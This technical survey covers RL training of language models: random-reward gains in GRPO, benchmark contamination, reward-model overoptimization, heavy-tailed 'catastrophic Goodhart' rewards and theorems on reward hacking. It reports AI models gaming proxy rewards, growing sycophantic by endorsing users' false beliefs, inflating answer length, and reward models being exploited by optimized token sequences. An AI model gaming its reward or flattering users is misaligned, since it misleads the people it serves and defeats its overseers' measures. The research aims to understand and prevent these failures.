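The simple forecast is that the model will change at random and learn nothing. The forecast is the same even if most sampled answers are correct, because the coin penalizes correct answers as often as it rewards them.

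*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems, started at 49.4% and rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1. Random rewards still improved accuracy when the probability of a reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1%. The gains mostly disappeared for other model families, such as Llama and OLMo, whose models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

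Shao and colleagues traced the gain to *clipping*, a part of GRPO that the simple calculation leaves out. GRPO makes several updates with the same batch of responses. If a token has a positive advantage, the loss stops raising its probability once it exceeds 1.2 times its value at sampling. If the advantage is negative, the loss stops lowering the probability once it falls below 0.8 times that value.

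These limits affect likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token that starts with a probability of 0.9 can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, but it can reach its lower limit of 0.72. Clipping therefore blocks some of the downward pushes and none of the upward ones, so coin-toss rewards raise the token's probability on average. A token that starts at 0.01 has limits of 0.012 and 0.008, so clipping can block pushes in both directions. Training should therefore reinforce the tokens that were already likely.

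Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses contained Python code, although the model couldn't run it. It answered 60.9% of questions correctly when it used code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. Making the model begin its response with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. Doing the same with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its accuracy by 21.6 points.

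The change in style can't account for the whole gain. If answers with code and answers without it had each stayed as accurate as before, increasing the share with code from 65% to 95.6% would have raised overall accuracy by only about 10 points. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that other changes, such as less repetition, may also have contributed.

Shao and colleagues tested the clipping explanation by disabling clipping and, separately, by making only one update per batch, so that clipping could never apply. Neither change produced a reliable gain over 650 steps, but results varied widely between random seeds, and some unclipped runs improved a great deal. In June 2025 they left the exact mechanism open. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, they name clipping bias as the explanation and write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

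### Contaminated benchmarks and unusual models

The starting score may also have been misleadingly low. Liu and colleagues found in March 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its usual prompt template and 69.0% without one, a difference almost as large as the gain from random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced that gain and argues that training mostly adapted the model to the template, restoring the accuracy it already had without one.

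It also suggests that the model had memorized test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the largest changes on two older benchmarks and little improvement on a newer one, and it reports the same pattern of contamination in Qwen3-8B. Shao and colleagues' own results also support this explanation. On problems from AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, rewards that weren't based on correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

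Contamination explains why the model had memorized solutions to recover, but not how random rewards led it to recover them. The contamination and clipping accounts are compatible, since clipping could strengthen a memorized solution just as it strengthens a preference for Python.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject the clipping account. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio is weaker evidence against the clipping account than it looks, because the ordinary part averages zero under random rewards and so grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ over $n$ independent responses. Corrections that all pushed in the same direction would grow in proportion to $n$, and at a ratio of 17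 they would match the ordinary part after $17^2 \approx 290$ responses.

Their training runs are a more serious objection. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 unclipped steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150. It also improved with clipping. Random rewards can therefore help a model outside the Qwen family. This doesn't rule out contamination, because Chen and colleagues say that both the model's base and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

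Chen and colleagues confirmed one consequence of the clipping analysis. The policy's entropy fell steadily with clipping, meaning that the model concentrated on fewer responses, but rose without clipping. Since accuracy could improve in either case, concentration can't be the only cause of the gains.

They propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most answers are already correct. In a group of 16 answers with 12 correct, a perfect checker would give the correct answers rewards that exceed the group average by a total of 3. By their formula, random labels reduce this total by 3 on average, to zero. The formula helps explain why strong models fluctuate less during training, but not why they improve.

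Some results don't fit any of these accounts neatly. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), random and other uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, although the model almost never wrote code. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and others, who found no consistent improvement from random rewards and attribute the reported gains to evaluation artefacts. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

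Researchers observed the anomaly before they explained it by clipping, so the explanation was not a prediction. Analysing the update the code actually performs shows why the expected gradient need not be zero, and correctly gives the direction in which entropy changes under clipping. To forecast accuracy, an analyst would also have to know which habits the model already had, whether those habits led to correct answers, and whether it had seen the test. *Spurious Rewards* recommends the easier precaution of training a second copy of the model on random rewards and comparing its gains with those from the real rewards.

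## Reward overoptimization: what theory says about the peak and the decline

Training can follow the gradient of the RLHF objective exactly and still make a policy worse, because the reward model only estimates what people want. Researchers therefore distinguish the *proxy reward*, the score that training optimizes, from the *gold reward*, a better score that stands in for what people want. *Overoptimization* begins when the gold reward starts to fall as the proxy reward keeps rising. It is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

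Theorists have tried to derive how much optimization is too much and which bad behaviour the policy will learn, neither of which the adage specifies.

### Proxy reward as gold reward plus noise

The simplest model treats the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an independent error, $r = g + \varepsilon$. Suppose that across the starting model's responses, $g$ and $\varepsilon$ are both normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. If a response has proxy reward $c$, its gold reward is $c/2$ on average, because $g$ and $\varepsilon$ play identical roles in the sum. With variances $v_g$ and $v_\varepsilon$, the general formula is

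$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid r = c] = \frac{v_g}{v_g + v_\varepsilon}\; c$$

Suppose the variances are equal and we pick the response with the highest proxy reward from a sample. In units of the gold reward's standard deviation, the best of 100 responses has an average proxy reward of 3.55 and an average gold reward of 1.77. For the best of 10,000, the averages are 5.45 and 2.72. The gold reward rises only half as fast as the proxy reward, but it keeps rising with more selection and never peaks.

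Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this formula and show that it holds approximately when the noise has a small bounded range. They also report the experiments that contradict the model's main prediction.

### The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured

Human labels are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide the gold rewards. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, using either best-of-$n$ sampling or reinforcement learning with PPO. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the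 model. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

Under both methods the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the data and differ between the two methods. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, best-of-$n$ sampling peaks at 4 nats, which corresponds to about 150 samples. The gain would fall to zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples.

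In the noise model with normal rewards, the optimal policy's gold reward is linear in $d$, so $b$ would be zero. Gao and colleagues attribute the $b$ term mainly to responses unlike those the reward model saw in training. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model may score longer answers higher without limit, even where extra length no longer helps.

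One of the paper's sample questions is a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? A 1.2-billion-parameter model generated the answers, and a 12-million-parameter proxy scored them. Among 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score (0.23) answered "a sponge" and had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the highest-scoring response described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a passable answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The smooth curves show averages over many questions, and a single question can behave quite differently.

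The strongest evidence for the best-of-$n$ formula is an advance prediction. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats. They then sampled up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats, and the curve they had fitted to the earlier data extrapolated well. They did the same extrapolation for reinforcement learning, but had already seen the later data when they chose the formula for it.

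This success depended little on the mathematics of the objective. The researchers found both formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted and extrapolated best. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so they expect it to be wrong near the start of training. They did not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

The fitted numbers did follow regular patterns. Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, which means a gentler decline. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, which surprised the researchers. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling to reach a given reward, so a safe KL limit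 for one method can't be used to set the limit for the other.

Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, as the formula for $\pi^*$ implies, but made no measurable difference to the gold reward at that divergence. The policy moved along the same gold-reward curve and settled sooner, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

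Their gold reward was a model's score, so the experiments leave out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want. They say the decline had often been observed before, and cite a 2020 paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that found very similar curves in toy environments where the proxy omitted some of the things people care about. That paper is a better candidate for an early theoretical warning of the decline than the noise model, whose prediction was wrong.

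### What makes the gold reward fall

The formula for $\pi^*$ gives an exact condition for the decline. Let $\lambda = 1/\beta$, so that a larger $\lambda$ means stronger optimization, and let $f$ be any measurable feature of a response, such as its length. As $\lambda$ increases, the log-probability of a response under the target distribution changes at the rate $r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]$. Responses with above-average reward gain and the rest lose. The average of $f$ therefore changes at the rate

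$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[f\,(r - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r])\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(f, r)$$

The covariance is positive if responses with more of the feature tend to have higher rewards. Now let $f$ be the gold reward. Its average rises while its covariance with the proxy reward is positive, and peaks when the covariance reaches zero. It falls once the policy's current responses with higher proxy rewards tend to have lower gold rewards.

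Independent noise can't cause this. The factor $e^{\lambda(g+\varepsilon)}$ equals $e^{\lambda g}e^{\lambda\varepsilon}$, so $g$ and $\varepsilon$ are still independent after the reweighting. The covariance of $g$ with $g + \varepsilon$ is then the variance of $g$, which is never negative. The noise doesn't have to be normal, as long as its tails are light enough for $Z$ to be finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), which is mainly about heavier tails, likewise attributes the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments to errors that depend on the quality of the response.

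*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a proxy overrates every response by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so selecting by it also causes no systematic decline.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, work out what the curve looks like for best-of-$n$ sampling. The answer depends on how the gold reward varies with a response's rank under the proxy. Let $u$ be the share of the model's responses that a given response beats on proxy reward, and suppose the gold reward is $u - u^{20}$. It rises with rank up to about the 85th percentile, then drops to zero at the top. The selected response has these averages:

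| Number of samples $n$ | Average proxy rank $u$ | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.16 |

If the gold reward rises with rank throughout, more samples always help. If it falls throughout, any selection lowers the average gold reward, and if it falls and then rises, the average can dip before it recovers. Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that any bounded gold reward gives a curve with at most one turning point. This is too strong, because a gold reward of $u - u^{100} + u^{10{,}000} - u^{1{,}000{,}000}$ gives a curve with peaks near $n = 10$ and $n = 100{,}000$. Their account works if the gold reward changes direction at most once as rank increases.

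Even a small region of disagreement between the proxy and the gold reward can cause a decline. In a test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, the proxy was identical to the gold reward except among the top-scoring responses, where the relationship was reversed. The average gold reward eventually fell as $n$ grew. The same work gives a method for finding the best $n$, but it requires gold scores for a sample of responses. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a stopping rule that requires less information. The rule uses a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, treating both as vectors, but it may stop training while the true reward is still rising.

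All these analyses, and *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024), came after Gao and colleagues' measurements. *Iterative Data Smoothing* shows that a reward model fitted to a limited number of comparisons can lead to overoptimization even when people's preferences follow the fitted model. These papers identify conditions for a decline, but the RLHF objective doesn't determine whether a particular reward model meets them.

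### How much gain the comparisons can support

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) instead derives a limit on how much any policy could gain from a given amount of data. The limit depends on the number of comparisons $M$ and the KL budget $K$, the largest average divergence allowed.

Their model is deliberately simple. Every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\tau$. Each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. Labellers compare $M$ pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and the policy then picks a suitable response. Its average gain over a starting model that knows nothing about the rewards satisfies

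$$\text{gain} \;\leq\; \tau \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof treats the two limits separately. The KL limit follows from the identity $J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, this time with the gold reward, measured from its average, in place of $r$. A KL divergence is never negative, so the expected reward of any policy within the budget is at most $\beta K + \beta \log Z$, for any positive $\beta$. Averaged over the possible rewards, $Z$ is $e^{\tau^2/2\beta^2}$. The gain is therefore at most

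$$\beta K + \frac{\tau^2}{2\beta}$$

This is smallest at $\beta = \tau/\sqrt{2K}$, where it equals $\tau\sqrt{2K}$.

For the data limit, note that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which on average at most $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data give no information about any other response, so its expected reward is just the average. At best, then, the policy knows the exact rewards of those $2pM$ responses and picks the highest. For $N$ such rewards and any $t > 0$,

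$$e^{\,t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i g_i]} \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,t \max_i g_i}\big] \;\leq\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,t g_i}\big] = N e^{t^2\tau^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms, dividing by $t$ and choosing the $t$ that minimizes the bound shows that the expected maximum is at most $\tau\sqrt{2\log N}$. The 1 in the formula covers cases where every suitable response in the data is below average.

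Aouad and colleagues also show that comparing every pair in a smaller set of responses can bring a policy within a constant factor of the limit. With 300,000 comparisons, that set has 774 responses. Noisy labels don't change the upper limit.

Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the data limit slowly. If $p = 1$, using 300,000 comparisons instead of 1,000 raises the limit by about a third, from 3.90 to 5.16 standard deviations. If only 1% of responses suit each prompt, the limit rises from 2.47 to 4.17.

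To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-$n$ sampling reached. For the smallest proxy, across ten training set sizes, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak reward, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$.

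Returns clearly diminish about as fast as a logarithm, but the square root is less certain. For the smallest proxy, the difference between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ was not statistically significant, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fitted slightly better. The square root fitted better for the larger proxies. The researchers found similar results when they replaced best-of-$n$ sampling with the exponential weights of the RLHF optimum, which they applied to the same sampled responses rather than training a policy.

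The experiment tests the shape of the curve but not the limit itself, because each fit had two free parameters and nobody measured $p$. Taken literally, the model would allow almost no gain here, since the test responses did not appear in the comparisons. Real reward models do better because they learn features, such as accuracy, that new responses share with old ones. The value of $p$ has to account for this generalization. It would also have to be small, because sampling 8,192 responses uses about 8 nats, and with $p = 1$ the KL limit would already be the lower one at around 1,500 comparisons.

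Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows like $\log(pM)$, and say that a faster-growing one risks overoptimization. But their theorem only bounds the gain from above, so the gold reward could level off without declining. Their proof implies such a plateau for an ideal proxy, which gives each response its expected gold reward given the data. Any policy that uses only those data then has the same average gold reward as proxy reward. A larger KL budget can't lower the highest achievable proxy reward, so it can't lower the gold reward either. In the noise model with equal variances, halving the proxy reward gives an ideal proxy.

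Scarce data can therefore explain why gains stop, but a decline requires a reward model whose scores differ systematically from what the data support. One example would be a neural network that extrapolates "longer is better" far beyond its training examples.

### Which habit grows: sycophancy and length

The covariance rule applies to habits as well as to the gold reward. If a feature is either present or absent and a share $q$ of responses have it, its covariance with the reward is $q(1-q)$ times the difference between the average reward with the feature and without it. Suppose 40% of a model's responses agree with a user's mistake, and these score 0.5 higher on average than responses that correct it. The covariance is $0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.12$. Optimizing with $\beta = 2$ raises the rate of agreement by about $0.12/2 = 0.06$, to about 46%. If corrections scored 0.5 higher, the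 rate would fall by about as much.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies this rule to sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. The paper traces the reward gap to labellers' preferences. If these preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly, the gap equals the average log-odds that labellers prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one.

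This average can be negative even when labellers usually prefer agreement to correction. Suppose 95% of agreeing responses win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, while the other 5% are so bad that they win only one in 10,000. Labellers then choose agreement 57% of the time, but the average log-odds is −0.08, so weak optimization slightly reduces sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for three reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers used different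 instructions to produce the two kinds of response, so some of the difference in scores may reflect a preference for an encouraging style.

They then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-$n$ sampling to a different model's responses. Sycophancy rose with $n$ on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and fell on the others. This confirmed a new prediction of the theory. The general finding that sycophancy can grow after RLHF dates back to at least 2022, so the theory's account of that finding is a retrodiction.

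A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its starting point across the full set of prompts. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so counting prompts would have suggested a decrease. To predict the overall direction, a forecaster needs to know the size of the score gap on each prompt and how often the starting model already agrees with the user.

Strong optimization can even reverse the direction in which a behaviour changes. Suppose half of the responses agree with the user, and all of these have reward 1. The other half correct the user, and 90% of these have reward 0 while 10% have reward 3, for an average of 0.3. Agreement has the higher average, and at $\beta = 2$ its share rises to 55%. But as $\beta$ falls further, the few corrections with reward 3 gain weight much faster, and the share of agreement drops to 48% at $\beta = 1$ and 15% at $\beta = 0.5$. Shapira and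 colleagues give a general version of this example. A forecast from average rewards is reliable only for small changes. For larger ones, the analyst needs the whole distribution of rewards.

Shapira and colleagues also expect more sycophancy when the same person writes a prompt and labels the responses, because that person is more likely than another labeller to believe a mistake in the prompt. They have not tested this prediction.

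Length works the same way. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on a reward that favoured long answers increased its average answer length on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the reward rescaled to account for length, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

The most direct test of the covariance rule is *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (November 2026). The researchers changed how much their reward models favoured features such as headers, lists and length. To forecast the effects, they sampled responses from the current policy, scored them with the old and new reward models, and calculated the covariance of each feature with the change in reward. They fixed every forecast before starting 54 training runs from six starting policies. For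 20 of the changes, the forecast had the same sign at every starting policy, and all 20 went in the predicted direction. After standardization, the forecasts explained 82% of the variation in the size of the changes.

The same covariance, measured over the first 30 training steps, also ranked the edits almost perfectly by how far they would drive the proxy reward above the gold reward. The initial response to an edit did not depend on $\beta$, which makes sense if training starts at the reference model, where the gradient of the KL penalty is zero. Later the changes levelled off before reaching the size that the target distribution implies, so the covariance rule predicted the direction of each change more reliably than its final size.

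These forecasts required the finished reward model and samples from the policy, but no training run. They covered only features that the researchers had chosen to measure. An analyst could check the same samples for other habits, but only those they thought to look for.

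## Predicted failures that have not appeared as stated

The theorem behind the independent-noise model of reward errors is true, but the model's forecast was wrong because real reward models do not meet the theorem's conditions.

When a theorem predicts a failure that doesn't appear, the theorem may still be true but its conditions may not be met. Developers then need to know what would cause them to be met. Other theorems have conditions so broad that they cover almost every objective. These are hard to refute, but they don't help anyone choose between objectives.

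### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso prove that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors make the proxy reward *heavy-tailed*. A reward $X$ has a heavy tail if the probability of very high values shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

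Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. A power law such as $P(X > x) = x^{-3}$ is heavy-tailed. A draw from this power law exceeds 100 with probability $10^{-6}$, compared with $4 \times 10^{-44}$ for an exponential distribution with $P(X > x) = e^{-x}$.

The proof constructs a policy that occasionally produces an extreme response and otherwise behaves like the reference model. For a threshold $t$ and some constant $c$, the policy raises the probability of a reward above $t$ to $c/t$. The table shows the result for the power law above, with $c = 10$.

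| Threshold $t$ | Probability of exceeding $t$, reference model | Probability of exceeding $t$, policy | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

As the threshold rises, the policy produces extreme responses less often, but their rewards grow in proportion, so the gain stays near 15. The KL divergence is roughly the probability of an extreme response times the logarithm of the factor by which the policy has raised that probability. The probability falls faster than the logarithm grows, so the divergence approaches zero. The gain can also be much larger. A policy whose reward exceeds a million 0.1% of the time gains 1,500 with a KL divergence of about 0.03 nats.

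The same trick doesn't work with the exponential distribution. Exceeding 1,000 with probability 1% then raises the mean by about 10 but requires a KL divergence of 9.9 nats. Getting the same gain with a threshold of a million requires about as much divergence.

If the gold reward is light-tailed, its average can't change much when the KL divergence is close to zero. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the gold reward stays near its value before training, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. In the RLHF objective, $Z$ is then infinite for every $\beta$, so the formula for $\pi^*$ doesn't define a policy and the objective has no maximum.

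The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case the gold reward might grow too. A model with a limited response length can produce only finitely many responses, so its rewards are bounded, but the theorem is still relevant in practice if rewards are heavy-tailed up to very high values.

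In a contrasting theorem, the optimal policy's gold reward grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, provided that the error and the gold reward are independent and light-tailed and the gold reward has no upper limit. The tails must in fact be thinner than every exponential, because an error with tail $e^{-x}$ already makes the normalising constant $Z$ infinite at $\beta = 1$.

Independence is hard to relax. In one of the paper's examples, the gold reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The error averages zero at every level of gold reward, but it varies widely when the gold reward is between −1 and 1 and is exactly zero elsewhere. Selecting for ever higher proxy rewards then brings the average gold reward to 1 and no further. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but within the noisy range a higher gold reward makes it easier to pass the threshold.)

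Research on Goodhart's law in general also finds that tails matter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines whether over-optimizing the measure is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and discrepancy are independent, and report that dependence doesn't change the outcome when both are light-tailed. That result must need further conditions, because a discrepancy equal to minus twice the goal is as light-tailed as the goal, yet it makes every gain in the measure a loss in the goal.

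### What the tails of reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, when the larger model rated 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model and when the smaller one rated 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but a language model rarely writes text like that. The errors could still be heavy-tailed if heavy tails in the error and the gold reward cancelled out, though this would be unusual.

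A sample of 16,000 reveals nothing about responses with a probability of one in a billion, which are the ones the theorem exploits. The researchers therefore also ran a gradient-guided search for token sequences with high scores. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with a baseline of −0.33, but its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of

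$$0.01 \times (1{,}340 - 4.6) \approx 13.35 \text{ nats}$$

and would gain only 0.026 in average reward. Choosing the best of about 1.7 million ordinary responses has the same KL divergence and would gain far more. The calculation probably overstates the cost somewhat, because a policy could spread its 1% over many sequences with similar scores. The search also covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. Still, these reward models gave no sign of the cheap, enormous rewards that the theorem needs.

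Later evidence agrees. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, write that widely used open reward models often appear light-tailed on familiar prompts. To study heavy tails they had to create them, by raising the size of each proxy reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and used a stronger reward model to supply the gold reward. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed. It rose and levelled off when they replaced KL with a Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$:

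$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

This divergence penalizes large probability ratios much more than KL does. For the policy in the last row of the table above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 18 nats, compared with 0.0003 for KL.

The experiment shows that exaggerated rewards can cause a collapse, but it doesn't reproduce the theorem. The gold reward collapsed as the KL divergence grew, which looks more like ordinary overoptimization than a policy that barely leaves the reference model. The comparison between penalties is also uneven. For orders above 1, the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the same $\beta$ makes the Rényi penalty stronger.

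GRPO limits the effect of heavy-tailed rewards because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight, no response can have an advantage above $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$, however large its reward. Dr. GRPO drops this division, so its advantages have no such limit.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to attack a reward model by feeding it token sequences directly, without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards grew without any artificial transformation. But these rewards came from a policy trained to exploit the reward model, whereas the theorem concerns responses drawn from the reference model. Measuring the tail before training therefore tests the theorem's condition, but it can miss high rewards that appear during training.

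### Rewards for faster code

A right-or-wrong reward can't have a heavy tail because it never exceeds 1, but a reward for speed can. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewrites C++ programs, and the reward for each correct program is its speedup over the original, which has no upper limit.

An extreme reward is dangerous only if it is an error. A program that really runs 100 times faster is what the developer wanted. That project measures time on a simulated processor so that timing noise can't be mistaken for a speedup. Measurements on real hardware are less reliable. *CUDA-L1* (2025), which trains a model to write faster code for graphics processors, reports that large false speedups occasionally appeared even after many repeated timings. Its developers rechecked suspicious results, including any speedup above threefold, on another processor.

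Many developers remove the heavy tail from the reward. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) caps its speed reward at 1.5, which a program reaches at a fourfold speedup. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) uses the logarithm of the speedup and gives no extra credit beyond a factor of 16. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) uses an uncapped logarithm to guide its search for faster programs. Even without a cap, a logarithm turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, which is light.

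These choices seem meant to address practical problems, such as noisy timings and outliers that dominate the reward, and they may also improve results. In *CUDA Agent* (2026), training on raw speedup produced about as many correct programs as rewarding set milestones, but the programs from raw-speedup training were much less optimized. None of these projects measured how heavy-tailed the errors are, so we don't know whether the theorem's condition ever holds in code or agent tasks. Removing the tail can also misstate the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose capped rewards give it no incentive to consider huge gains or losses.

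### Almost every proxy is hackable

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when optimizing an imperfect proxy is guaranteed to be safe. They call two reward functions *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected value of one and lowers that of the other. They prove that over all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one is constant.

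A proxy can rank every response correctly and still be hackable. Suppose responses A, B and C have gold rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and proxy rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. A policy that always gives B has a gold reward of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0.6. A policy that gives A 55% of the time and C otherwise has 0.55 on both. Switching from the mixture to B raises the proxy reward and lowers the gold reward, so the pair is hackable. For a single prompt, such a switch exists unless the proxy is constant or is a positive multiple of the gold reward plus a constant.

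Considering only policies with nearly optimal proxy reward doesn't help, and neither does requiring the policy to be almost deterministic. A KL limit doesn't help either, because it still allows small changes in every direction from the reference model.

Guarantees are possible when there are finitely many policies to compare. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that either cleans or skips each of three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning two of the rooms is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) obtains an unhackable pair of reward functions by comparing only two policies, the reference policy and the optimal policy for the repaired proxy.

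The theorem shows that unless a reward model is essentially perfect, no one can prove that every policy change that raises its score is harmless. But the label "hackable" applies equally to the proxy that was off by 0.1 and to one that rewards insulting the user. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive. Using the label to forecast failures is like predicting a tornado every day, which earns a Peirce score of zero because it doesn't distinguish days with tornadoes from days without them.

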